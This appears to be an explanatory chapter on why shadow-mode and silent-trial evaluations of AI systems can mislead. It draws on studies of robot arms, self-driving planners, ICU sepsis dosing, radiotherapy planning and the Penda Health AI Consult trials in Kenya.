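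### Running a new version beside the current one

Comparing the months before and after a software update mixes the effect of the update with the effects of everything else that changed. Developers can avoid this by running the new version in shadow mode beside the current one, so both receive the same inputs at the same time. Reviewers can then adjudicate the cases where the two versions disagree, as Medtronic's experts did with its heart-monitor networks.

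Keeping the old version running in shadow for a few weeks after an update also helps to explain later changes in the disagreement rate. If clinicians start to disagree more often with both versions in the same week, the update is unlikely to be the cause.

*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a shadow stage adds to isolated testing for embodied agents, AI systems that control a body such as a robot. The experiments all used a simulated robot arm that had to grasp, align and place objects. The researchers created upgrades to the arm's skills, some deliberately faulty. They tested upgrades first in a sandbox, an isolated environment with set tasks and added disturbances, and then in shadow, while the current version controlled the arm.

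The sandbox found 60% of the regressions that these two stages caught, and the shadow runs found the other 40%. On average, the shadow runs in each repetition of the experiment found eight cases of unstable retrying, in which an upgrade repeated its attempts too often. The sandbox found none of these, apparently because they depended on the timing of live inputs. The sandbox found 24 cases of behaviour drifting towards or past the limits set by the robot's rules, and the shadow runs found another 17. The sandbox found all six cases in which an upgrade made it harder to recover from a failure.

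Qin and colleagues also estimated the effect of removing the shadow stage, mainly by recalculating results from recorded runs. The share of activated upgrades that led to unsafe behaviour rose from zero to 6.2%, while the arm's success rate barely changed, from 67.7% to 67.2%. A team that judged upgrades only by task success would have seen little reason to keep the shadow stage.

The 40% figure depends on which faults the researchers built and how demanding they made the sandbox, so it is not an estimate for real robots. The "live" inputs also came from a simulator. On a physical robot, an upgrade running in shadow never closes the gripper, so the log could not show how often the upgrade's attempts would fail and need repeating.

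## Why the log cannot show what the system's own actions would cause

Driving software in shadow mode never has to recover from its own mistakes, because each new plan starts from wherever the human has put the car. The log can therefore show how often the software goes wrong from positions that a human driver reaches, but not how well it would drive from positions that only its own mistakes would lead to.

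### How small errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how large this effect can be for a system that learns by copying an expert. Suppose the system makes a mistake with probability e at each step, measured in situations the expert gets into. If the system then acts alone for T steps, and a bad step adds a loss of at most 1, its expected total loss can exceed the expert's by as much as e × T².

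With e = 0.001 and T = 100 (ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second), that limit is 10. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the total loss would grow linearly, as e × T, and would be 0.1.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) illustrates where the square comes from with a system that never recovers from its first mistake. In a 100-step run, a first mistake on step 1 spoils all 100 steps, and one on step 50 spoils 51. The chance of at least one mistake in the run is 9.5%, and the first mistake spoils about half the run on average, so the expected loss is about 4.9 steps.

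| Steps | Each mistake spoils one step | The first mistake spoils all later steps | Upper limit, e × T² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

At 1,000 steps, or less than two minutes of driving, the limit equals the number of steps. From then on, the limit guarantees nothing, even though the system is right 99.9% of the time in the situations the expert encounters.

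*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) explains that the worst case occurs in some problems, but that growth is linear if the expert can recover from any single mistake within a few steps and e is the error rate in situations the system itself creates. The paper's training method, DAgger, collects data on those situations by letting the system act and recording what the expert would have done. An ordinary shadow log instead records what the system would have done while the human acts, so it gives the error rate only for situations the human creates.

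Steering and braking may be harder to copy than choices from a short list. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that with continuous controls, an imitator's errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even in a stable system, where disturbances die away by themselves, if the imitator is smooth and deterministic and learns only from the expert's data. In one simulation, a controller that did nothing made larger errors than a simple imitator at first but smaller ones later, because its errors didn't accumulate.

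These are worst cases constructed for a proof, so they don't predict how a particular car will behave. Simchowitz and colleagues also found that committing to several actions at a time, or training on demonstrations with enough variation, can reduce the problem.

### Do open-loop scores predict driving?

Researchers can test in a simulator whether compounding errors matter in practice, by scoring a planner on recorded drives and then letting it drive. Codevilla, López and colleagues did this in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), with 45 models that steered a car through a simulated town. Among the better half of the models, steering error on ordinary recordings had a correlation of only 0.39 with the share of routes completed, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

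Adding images from cameras that pointed 30 degrees to the left and right raised the correlation to 0.77. These images resemble what a car would see after turning off course, so they test whether a model can recover. A shadow log recorded with a careful driver contains few such images.

Averages can also hide the mistakes that matter. Codevilla and colleagues compared two models with similar steering errors. One completed most of its trials, and the other crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction.

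In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found that open-loop and closed-loop scores could move in opposite directions. They used nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded traffic, which scores planners from 0 to 100.

| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop, other cars replay the recording | Closed-loop, other cars react |
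|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| IDM (simple rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (rules with forecasting) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid (PDM-Closed with learned corrections) | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| The human's recorded path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

PDM-Open predicted the human's path better than the other planners in the main comparison, although its only inputs were its own recent motion and the centre line of its route, with no information about other cars. When it drove, each new prediction built on its earlier errors, and in one example it eventually left the road.

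Dauner and colleagues built PDM-Hybrid by correcting only the part of PDM-Closed's plan more than two seconds ahead, to bring it closer to what a human would do. The open-loop score doubled, but the closed-loop scores stayed the same because the simulated car's controller used only the first two seconds of each plan. A shadow log that compared long plans could therefore record a large drop in disagreement after an update that would not change how the car drives.

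### Better scores, but still a gap

Newer open-loop scores check whether a plan is dangerous instead of measuring its distance from the human's path, and they predict closed-loop results much better. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) tested 83 planners. Path distance barely correlated with closed-loop performance. A score based on collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort had a correlation of 0.83.

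A second stage of testing raised the correlation to 0.89. Cao and colleagues created new starting positions up to two metres to either side of the point the human had reached after four seconds, and had each planner plan again from there. They gave the most weight to the positions closest to where the planner's first plan would have taken it. As with the side cameras in 2018, the gain came from testing the planner away from the human's path. The planners received perfect information about the traffic around them, so the result does not cover errors in detecting other road users.

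*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for eight planners on two benchmarks. NAVSIM scores plans against recorded drives, while Bench2Drive has planners drive through simulated towns where other traffic reacts to them. The planners ranked in nearly the same order on the two overall scores, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

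NAVSIM's progress subscore correlated at 0.83 with the closed-loop result, but its collision subscore correlated at only 0.45. One reason for the weaker correlation is that all eight planners' collision scores fell in a narrow range, from 97.8 to 99.5. Another is that Bench2Drive penalizes excessive caution. SafeDrive had the best collision score but came only fifth in closed-loop driving, probably because it drove too slowly.

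A car that is slightly slow for four seconds is penalized very little in an open-loop test. Wang and colleagues suggest that over a whole route, the same slowness may make the car miss a green light, wait through the red, fall behind schedule and run out of time. They did not test this possible explanation.

Eight planners are too few to be confident in the exact figure of 0.90, especially since one planner's Bench2Drive score can vary by about five points between runs. Even if the rank correlation were perfect, open-loop scores would show only which of two planners drives better in the simulator, not how often either would crash. Open-loop scores may be more useful for comparing versions of one system. Wang and colleagues cite work at Waymo that found a regular relationship between open-loop error and closed-loop failures within one family of models, but not between families.

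The gap between open-loop and closed-loop results persists with newer methods. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) reports a large gap for planners that generate many possible paths, even in simulators with realistic images. Adjusting each plan before the car's controller carries it out reduces the gap without retraining the planner. This suggests that some of the gap comes from turning plans into movement, a step that shadow mode omits.

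### A road test over 236 kilometres

*Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests* (Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which an adapted version of Autoware, an open-source driving system, drove a van in mixed traffic. The route included city streets, rural roads and motorway. Over 26 rides and 236 km, people took control 30 times, or about once every eight kilometres.

| Main cause | Takeovers |
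|---|---|
| Detecting or tracking objects and signals | 12 |
| Planning | 8 |
| Unnecessary caution by the safety driver | 6 |
| Hardware | 3 |
| Locating the van | 1 |

A shadow run could probably have exposed many of the detection failures, such as a bus that the software missed. Other problems would have been much harder to see. The software sometimes stopped safely but then couldn't find a way past a parked vehicle, and a remote operator had to resolve five deadlocks. In shadow mode, the driver would have steered round the vehicle and the software would have planned next from the clear road beyond, so the log would have recorded a total blockage as a few seconds of disagreement.

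A shadow run cannot test the connection between the software and the van's controls. Twice, that connection failed while the van was steering, and the van nearly hit the edge of the road.

The researchers did not report a shadow run of the same software on the same route, so their test doesn't show what share of the failures shadow mode would have missed.

### What simulation repairs and what it assumes

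A simulation built from a recorded drive shows what happens after the software makes a mistake, but the result depends on how the other simulated road users behave.

"Closed-loop" can mean several things. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classifies the first version of NAVSIM as open-loop because the planner makes one plan and receives no feedback. It places the second version, which uses Cao and colleagues' method, closer to closed-loop testing. AlpaSim goes further by rendering new camera images as the car moves. But in the AlpaSim tests in *Lao Siji* (2026), a study of a planner adapted from Openpilot, the other road users still move as they did in the recording. The car's steering errors therefore affect what its cameras see next, but no other road user brakes or gives way in response to it.

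Replayed cars can cause false alarms like the one Weber and colleagues described, and can hide real dangers. Dauner and colleagues point out that objects can suddenly appear in front of a simulated car when it gets ahead of the human's recorded position.

Simulators can make other cars react according to a rule instead of replaying their recorded movements. The commonly used Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its distance to the car ahead. Dauner and colleagues found such cars unrealistically passive. The cars also keep strictly to the centre of their lanes. In Cao and colleagues' simulations, pedestrians still follow their recorded movements even when the cars react.

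The human's recorded path in the earlier table scored 94 when other cars replayed the recording and 80 when they followed the rule. The path was the same in both tests, so the 14-point difference came from the assumptions about how the other cars behave.

A planner may also score higher if it follows the same rule as the simulated traffic. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents nuPlan results, raises this concern about IDM. The shared rule probably doesn't explain IDM's lead over the learned planners in Dauner and colleagues' tests, because IDM scored nearly as well when the other cars only replayed the recording.

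Finally, researchers must decide which recordings are good enough to simulate. Cao and colleagues removed scenes with water droplets or glare on the cameras, as well as poor-quality reconstructions. This makes the images more reliable, but it also removes conditions in which driving software may struggle. Their score also ignores a rule violation if the human driver committed the same one in that scene. A planner can therefore follow the human across a line to pass an obstacle without losing points, but it also loses no points for some errors the human shared.

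### Estimating the value of a treatment nobody gave

Doctors cannot simulate a patient nearly as realistically as engineers can simulate a car. They can use off-policy evaluation, which takes records of decisions made in one way and estimates how well a different way of deciding would work. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) recommends this method because a silent trial can measure how a model behaves on current patients, but estimating the effect of acting on its output requires causal inference.

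The simplest method is the inverse-propensity estimator. In the notation used for the log, it is

V̂ = (1 / n) × Σ [a_h = a_s] × y / p(a_h | x)

The square bracket equals 1 if the doctor's action matched the system's proposal and 0 if it didn't. The outcome y is 1 if the patient recovered and 0 otherwise, and n is the number of patients. The propensity p(a_h | x) is the probability that doctors would choose action a_h for a patient with recorded characteristics x. The estimator treats the doctors' choices as a sampling scheme, in which each patient who received the proposed treatment represents similar patients who did not, just as each reviewed agreement represented others in the earlier estimates of error rates.

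Suppose 1,000 similar patients could receive drug A or drug B. Doctors give A to 800 and B to 200, while the system proposes B for everyone. Of the 200 who receive B, 150 recover. Each patient's probability of receiving B, or propensity, is 0.2, so each recovery counts five times. The estimated recovery rate under the system is therefore 150 × 5 / 1,000, or 75%.

The 800 disagreements add nothing to the sum, so the estimate is 75% whether 500 or 700 of those patients recovered. They received drug A, and we can't tell from their outcomes what drug B would have done for them. Their records do help establish how often doctors choose each drug and how well usual care works, but an estimate of the value of the system's proposal must be based on similar patients who received the proposed drug.

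Disagreements are the most informative cases in the log when reviewers can judge which action was right, but when only the patient's response can show this, the useful evidence comes from the agreements.

### Two conditions that often fail in intensive care

The estimator needs the same two conditions as filling in missing outcomes from similar cases. One is overlap, which means doctors sometimes gave the proposed treatment to that kind of patient. If they never gave drug B to patients with kidney failure, the records cannot show how it would affect them. If they rarely gave it, a single death can change the result a lot.

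The other assumption is no unmeasured confounding, meaning that no unrecorded factor affects both the doctor's choice and the patient's outcome. Suppose doctors give B mainly to patients who look stronger, but don't record this. More of the patients on B will then recover even if the drug is useless, and collecting more data of the same kind won't remove the error.

The AI Clinician, a program for treating sepsis, shows how hard these conditions are to meet. Komorowski and colleagues introduced it in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. It learned from hospital records to recommend doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) every four hours. In a separate set of patients, mortality was lowest among those whose doctors had given doses that matched its recommendations.

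Overlap is a problem because the program makes a series of decisions. Gottesman and colleagues (2019) warned in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* that the number of patients whose whole treatment matches a program's advice shrinks rapidly as decisions accumulate. Three days of four-hour intervals contain 18 decisions. If doctors matched the program 80% of the time, independently at each decision, only 1.8% of patients would match throughout. At 50%, only about one patient in 262,000 would. Estimators that use a model to fill in the missing outcomes need fewer complete matches, but they depend on the model being right.

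Confounding is just as serious. Doctors give the highest doses of vasopressors to patients in the deepest shock, who are also the most likely to die. A program that recommended low doses for everyone would agree with doctors mainly about the healthier patients, so mortality would be lower where the two agreed, whether or not low doses were better. Adjusting for blood pressure and laboratory results helps, but doctors also respond to signs that may not be recorded, such as a patient's colour or growing confusion.

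In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor and colleagues (2022) defined four kinds of hazardous dosing decision and counted how often the AI Clinician and human doctors made them. The program made fewer of three kinds, and the difference in the fourth was not statistically significant. Because this test checks doses against rules, it needs no data on what the program's doses would have caused, but it also can't show whether those doses would help more patients survive.

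### The respiratory-support study

*Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence* (Lu, Miller and colleagues, 2025) examines the choice between two ways of helping patients breathe. High-flow oxygen is warmed and delivered rapidly through the nose, while noninvasive ventilation usually pushes air in through a tight mask. Either may spare a patient from intubation, in which doctors insert a tube into the windpipe and connect it to a ventilator.

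The study used records of 1,261 intensive care stays in San Diego. One model estimated which treatment was less likely to end in intubation, and a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then checked the advice against clinical guidelines and could change it. Because the study was retrospective, the advice could not have influenced the doctors, so the data have the same form as a shadow log.

| Final advice | Treatment received | Patients | Intubated |
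|---|---|---|---|
| High-flow oxygen | High-flow oxygen | 188 | 46 (24%) |
| High-flow oxygen | Mask ventilation | 17 | 9 (53%) |
| Mask ventilation | Mask ventilation | 274 | 58 (21%) |
| Mask ventilation | High-flow oxygen | 485 | 139 (29%) |

In both groups, patients whose care matched the advice were less likely to need intubation. The 53% figure comes from only 17 patients and has a 95% interval from about 31% to 74%. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex, other illnesses, organ failure and a risk score, the link remained for patients advised to have the mask but fell just short of statistical significance for those advised to have high-flow oxygen.

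Differences in how sick the patients were could produce this pattern even if the two treatments worked equally well. Suppose that, of the 205 patients advised to have high-flow oxygen, 170 were moderately ill with a 20% chance of intubation, and 35 were severely ill with a 60% chance. Suppose also that doctors could see the difference at the bedside and gave the mask mostly to the severely ill.

| | Moderately ill | Severely ill | Expected intubations |
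|---|---|---|---|
| High-flow oxygen | 167 | 21 | 46 of 188 (24%) |
| Mask ventilation | 3 | 14 | 9 of 17 (53%) |

These invented patients reproduce the study's figures exactly, although the choice of treatment made no difference to any of them. The example requires a strong hidden pattern, in which 40% of the severely ill and 2% of the others got the mask. If real patients differed in severity, the recorded measures of illness would also capture some of that difference. The example shows that the study's comparison could look the same if the advice were useless, but not that the advice was useless.

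Confounding could also explain the result for patients advised to have the mask. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that some reasons for avoiding a mask, such as the patient's mental state or actively vomiting blood, require immediate bedside assessment and are not readily available in the records. A doctor who chose high-flow oxygen for a confused or bleeding patient would count as departing from the advice. If that patient later needed intubation, the advice would look better in the records, even though following it could have been dangerous.

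The test may also have favoured the model. It was trained on 80% of the patients and then applied to all of them, so it had already learned from many of the outcomes used to judge its advice. If the model had partly memorized which patients did well on high-flow oxygen, it would recommend high-flow oxygen for those patients, and care that matched its advice would then appear successful.

Three intensive care doctors reviewed 20 cases, chosen to include difficult ones. The system's final advice followed the guidelines in 19 cases, but the doctors agreed with it overall in only 13. They judged that errors in two cases could have caused severe harm or death. Lu and colleagues describe their results as associations and plan to test the system on future patients.

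### When good care makes a warning look false

Usual treatment can also distort the record when a model predicts an event instead of recommending a treatment. Suppose a silent model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors, who don't see the warnings, notice and treat 40 of the 60 and prevent deterioration in 30. The record then shows 30 deteriorations among 100 warnings, so the model appears to be right 30% of the time, although 60% of its warnings were correct.

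If doctors on another ward notice all 60 and treat them equally well, they prevent 45 deteriorations, and the same model appears to be right only 15% of the time. Better care therefore lowers the model's apparent accuracy. A team that compared the wards by this measure might think the model had failed on the ward with the more attentive staff, even though it had identified the same number of people in danger on both.

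Neither the 30% nor the 60% measures the benefit of showing the warnings. On the first ward, the model could help most with the 20 patients whom doctors missed, and perhaps with some of the ten whose treatment failed, if they were treated too late. On the second ward, the model could at best prompt earlier treatment. To estimate the benefit, the team needs to know when staff first recognized the danger and how much difference earlier treatment makes, and a list of correct predictions includes neither.

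Training on such records can turn the distortion into a harmful recommendation. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a model that predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with asthma. Those patients had done well because hospitals treated them as high-risk and gave them intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home might have denied patients with asthma the care that had kept earlier patients alive.

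### Conversations after the first reply

A chatbot's reply influences what the user writes next, so a shadow test of a chatbot has the same limitation as one of driving software. The user's next message responds to the existing chatbot, and a new model running in shadow must continue a conversation that contains the existing chatbot's reply instead of its own.

Suppose a customer asks why a bill has gone up. The existing chatbot explains that a discount has ended and offers to renew it. The new model lists three possible reasons and asks which tariff the customer has. A reviewer might rate both replies as accurate and polite, but a customer who received the new model's reply would have to find the name of the tariff, and might give up. The log would not show that extra work or the abandoned conversation.

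tianpan.co's *The Shadow Deploy That Proved Nothing*, a blog post from June 2026, describes a team that releases a model after a successful shadow run and sees its results with users collapse within a day. The post names no company and gives no data, so it supports the reasoning without showing how often this happens. It recommends using shadow runs to catch crashes and malformed replies, and judging quality by whether users complete what they came to do.

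That measure requires some users to see the new replies. If that is too risky, the post suggests having a language model play the user and continue the conversation from the new reply. As with simulated traffic, the result depends on how closely the simulated user resembles a real one. For example, if the model patiently answers every question, the simulation won't show that a real customer would have left after the second question.

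## How people change once they see the output

In a silent trial the clinician works without the system's output, so the record shows how well the system and the clinician do separately but not how well they would do together. Once the output is on the screen, the clinician may ignore good advice, follow bad advice, or check less carefully because the computer is also checking.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) defines automation bias as the tendency to accept an AI's answer as correct and then disregard contrary information or fail to look for it. Alert fatigue has the opposite effect, because people who get too many needless warnings start to ignore even the important ones.

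### One silent record, many possible results

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, first alone and then after reading CORA's answer. CORA is a language model that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. The physicians were right 70.8% of the time alone and 82.6% with CORA.

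Their first answers form a small shadow log, because they gave them before seeing CORA's. The study's figures imply these counts for the 736 decisions:

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Physician right at first** | 473 | 48 |
| **Physician wrong at first** | 171 | 44 |

CORA by itself was right in 644 cases, or 87.5%. The physicians did better with its help than without it, but not as well as CORA did.

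Let u be the share of the 171 cases in which physicians switched to CORA's right answer, and v the share of the 48 in which they gave up their own right answer. If they changed no other answers, their final accuracy would be

(521 + 171u − 48v) / 736

Physicians would score 94% if they took all the good advice and none of the bad, and 64% if they took all the bad and none of the good. The shadow log would be the same in both cases. In the study, physicians took 64% of the good advice and 35% of the bad, which would give a score of 83.4%. The reported score was 82.6% because they also changed six right answers to wrong ones when CORA was right.

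Whether physicians kept their own answer or switched to CORA's depended heavily on whether they thought CORA's sources supported its answer. When the physician was wrong and CORA was right, physicians switched to CORA's answer in 77% of cases if they judged that at least one source supported it, and in 34% if they judged that none did. When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they did.

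That last figure comes from very few decisions. The researchers also didn't assign supporting citations at random, so a persuasive answer may have made its sources look more relevant than they were. And they asked the physicians to rate every source, which probably made them read more carefully than they would in a busy clinic.

The clinician can change the model's output too. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 61 published cases to 21 configurations of eight language models, with and without a clinician's reasoning. When the models were given an expert's reasoning, the share of outputs that included the correct diagnosis rose by an average of 20 percentage points, partly because the models repeated what the expert had suggested. When the reasoning lacked the correct diagnosis, the share fell by an average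 of five points. It fell by 30 points for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and barely changed for Gemini 3 Pro. A model that reads only the chart during a silent trial may therefore make different proposals from the logged ones once clinicians tell it what they suspect.

### Unsafe advice at a simulated bedside

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) at Imperial College London tested whether doctors would catch dangerous advice in a more realistic setting. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, 38 intensive care physicians worked in a mock ward with a patient mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician chose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor for six patients with sepsis, first without advice and then after seeing a recommendation on a screen. The researchers had invented the 228 recommendations they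 showed, and 76 were unsafe, with doses far too high or too low.

The physicians then said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. They would have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations and 83% of the unsafe ones, or 92% of the unsafe ones if cases in which they asked for a senior opinion are included. In half of the unsafe cases, the nurse then used a script to try to change the physician's mind, and succeeded only 5% of the time.

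These physicians clearly did not follow the AI's advice blindly, but errors in real use could be harder to catch because the doses in the study were extreme and the physicians were under no time pressure. A third of the advice was also unsafe, which may have made them wary. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their strict definition of "unsafe" could make the stopping rate look too high.

Physicians also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, which matters because most advice from a usable system would be safe. If 10 of every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, then at the study's rates physicians would stop about eight of those and 287 of the safe ones. A silent trial would count the 287 as good advice, but in actual use patients would not receive it.

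Nagendran and colleagues found that the 19 physicians whose eye-tracking glasses worked looked at the AI screen about 37% more often when the advice was unsafe. Almost all of the extra attention went to the recommendation, not to the four explanations beside it, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest difference in attention to the explanations. The physicians also did not look back at the chart or monitor more often after unsafe advice than after safe advice. They may not have needed to, since an extreme dose is easy to recognize. They might have had to recheck the patient's data to notice a subtler error.

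### When a real patient will get the treatment

The Imperial simulation put no patients at risk. An earlier study in Toronto tested whether physicians choose differently when their choice could harm a patient. McIntosh, Conroy and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment*, studied a program that designs radiotherapy for prostate cancer using the plans of 99 past patients. Radiation oncologists compared each of its plans with one made by a human specialist, without knowing which was which. The first 50 patients had already been treated, while the next 50 received whichever plan the oncologist chose.

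| | Past patients | Patients awaiting treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's plan acceptable | 92% | 86% |
| Machine's plan chosen over the human's | 83% | 61% |

The first phase closely resembles blinded adjudication of a disagreement log, because no patient's treatment depends on the experts' answer. In practice, oncologists chose the machine's plan for about three patients in five, whereas a team that stopped after the first phase would have expected about five in six.

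According to the paper, as quoted in Ridley's *Will physicians trust radiation therapy planned by AI?*, the main cause was a change in "the perception and preference of the treating physician". Thomas Purdie, the senior author, told Borfitz (2021), in *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine*, that when the two plans were of similar quality, physicians seemed to go back to the kind they had used before.

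Purdie's account fits the figures fairly well. The share of acceptable plans fell only slightly, so most of the change was in which of two usable plans the oncologists preferred. The blinding makes general distrust of AI a less likely cause, unless the oncologists could recognize the machine's style. But the two phases involved different patients, and with 50 in each, the true fall in preference for the machine's plans could plausibly be from about 5 to 39 percentage points.

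Despite the drop, the hospital went on to use machine-generated plans for most of its prostate cancer patients, according to UHN's *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it* (2021). The software took about six months to build, and getting everyone comfortable with the process took more than two years.

### Advice that clinicians ignored in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and an internship. In 2024, Penda added a tool called AI Consult to its record system. A clinician could press a button to send the visit notes to GPT-4o, which returned comments on the diagnosis and treatment.

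For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 of these visits. In 62% of them, the clinician changed nothing after reading the advice. The reviewers judged the advice actively harmful in 115 visits, and some or all of that advice appeared in the final notes of 67 of them. By the study's calculation, clinicians acted on 58% of harmful advice but 22% of beneficial advice.

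The two percentages are hard to compare, although together they look like the worst possible combination. When the researchers re-examined the most serious cases, they found that the model had often endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who left the notes unchanged would count as having followed harmful advice, even though they might have done the same without it. The study had no comparison group to show what clinicians would have done without the tool.

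### Showing the output to half the clinicians

Penda's next version of AI Consult provided such a group. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how it runs automatically whenever a clinician finishes a section of the record. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

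Penda spent much of its development time on avoiding alert fatigue. In early tests, red alerts about gaps in the patient's history appeared so often that the team made the rule more lenient. Acknowledging a red alert could also trigger a new check while the clinician was still typing, which led to another red alert. Engineers later fixed this fault.

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda turned on the alerts for a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, AI Consult ran in shadow mode. It sent their notes to the language model and stored the replies, but the clinicians saw no alerts. The two groups had 57 and 49 clinicians and handled 39,579 visits between them. The paper's headline figure is 39,849, but its group totals add up to the smaller number. The Dane County bail trial similarly produced a recommendation for every case but showed it to the judge in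 only half of them.

Korom and colleagues tracked how often visits "started red", meaning the first check of any section produced a red alert, and how often they were "left in red", meaning the last check of any section did.

| | Alerts hidden | Alerts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Left in red, start of study | 35–40% | 35–40% |
| Left in red, end of study | 40% | 20% |
| Started red, start of study | 45–50% | 45% |
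| Started red, end of study | 45–50% | 35% |

For the first month, showing the alerts made little difference. The system slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, so some advice came too late to be useful. Penda made the system faster and, from March, also coached clinicians, appointed enthusiastic colleagues as advisers, and told each clinician how their left-in-red rate compared with others'.

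A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. From March onward, clinicians who saw the alerts made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those who didn't. In the first month the reductions were 6% and 4%, small enough to be due to chance. The language model was the same throughout, so no one could have predicted this difference from a silent test of its accuracy. But Penda was also adjusting its instructions to the model during the first month, so the study can't separate the effect of coaching from the effect of technical improvements.

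### What the hidden group adds

Penda ran AI Consult silently for one group and showed its alerts to another. About 40% of visits in the silent group ended with an unresolved red alert, while the rate fell to 20% in the group that saw the alerts. Because the same system checked both groups' notes during the same weeks, the difference measures the effect of showing the output, along with the coaching that came with it. With only a silent group, Penda would not have known how many of the alerts clinicians would have acted on. If everyone had seen the alerts, it would not have known how much of the fall was due to them.

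The started-red rate fell only among clinicians who saw the alerts, so they had probably learned to avoid some mistakes before AI Consult flagged them. Easier cases or a more lenient version of the model could also have lowered the rate, but either should have lowered it in the hidden group too. If a team used these clinicians' decisions as the human baseline for a later version, it would be comparing that version with people the earlier one had trained.

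Comparing all visits is safer than comparing only those with a red alert, because it follows the random assignment. Diagnostic errors were 31.5% lower in the red-alert visits, where the tool had most to offer. This was twice the overall reduction. But if clinicians have learned to avoid the common mistakes, the visits in which they still trigger a red alert may differ from those in the hidden group.

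A lower left-in-red rate shows only that fewer visits ended with a red alert from AI Consult, which clinicians could achieve partly by writing more. By the end of the study, the median note was about 600 characters long among clinicians who saw the alerts and 490 among those who didn't. The physician panel's ratings are better evidence, but the panel saw only the notes, so fuller notes may have made the same care look better. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error, with kappas between 0.22 and 0.29. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

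The evidence that patients benefited was weaker. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the group with visible alerts said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the group with hidden alerts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients did not respond to the follow-up call. Visits also took longer when alerts were visible, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

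Hiding the alerts may have harmed some patients. Staff filed five safety reports about patients in the hidden group. In three, AI Consult had raised red alerts that might have prevented the lapse if the clinician had seen and followed them. One of those three patients, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died. In the other group, an infant with low oxygen died after several red alerts early in the study, when the alerts did not always appear on the screen. We cannot know whether acting on the alerts would have saved either patient, because the records show only what happened under the care they received.

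### A trial with patient outcomes

A trial of AI Consult's effect on patients followed almost immediately. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

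Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the 95% interval ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. They designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

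Reviewers were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the notes of clinicians who had the tool. They also examined 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The reviewers thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28%. Unlike the 2025 study, the trial added no incentives for using the tool, so it may better show what happens when a clinic simply turns on such a tool.

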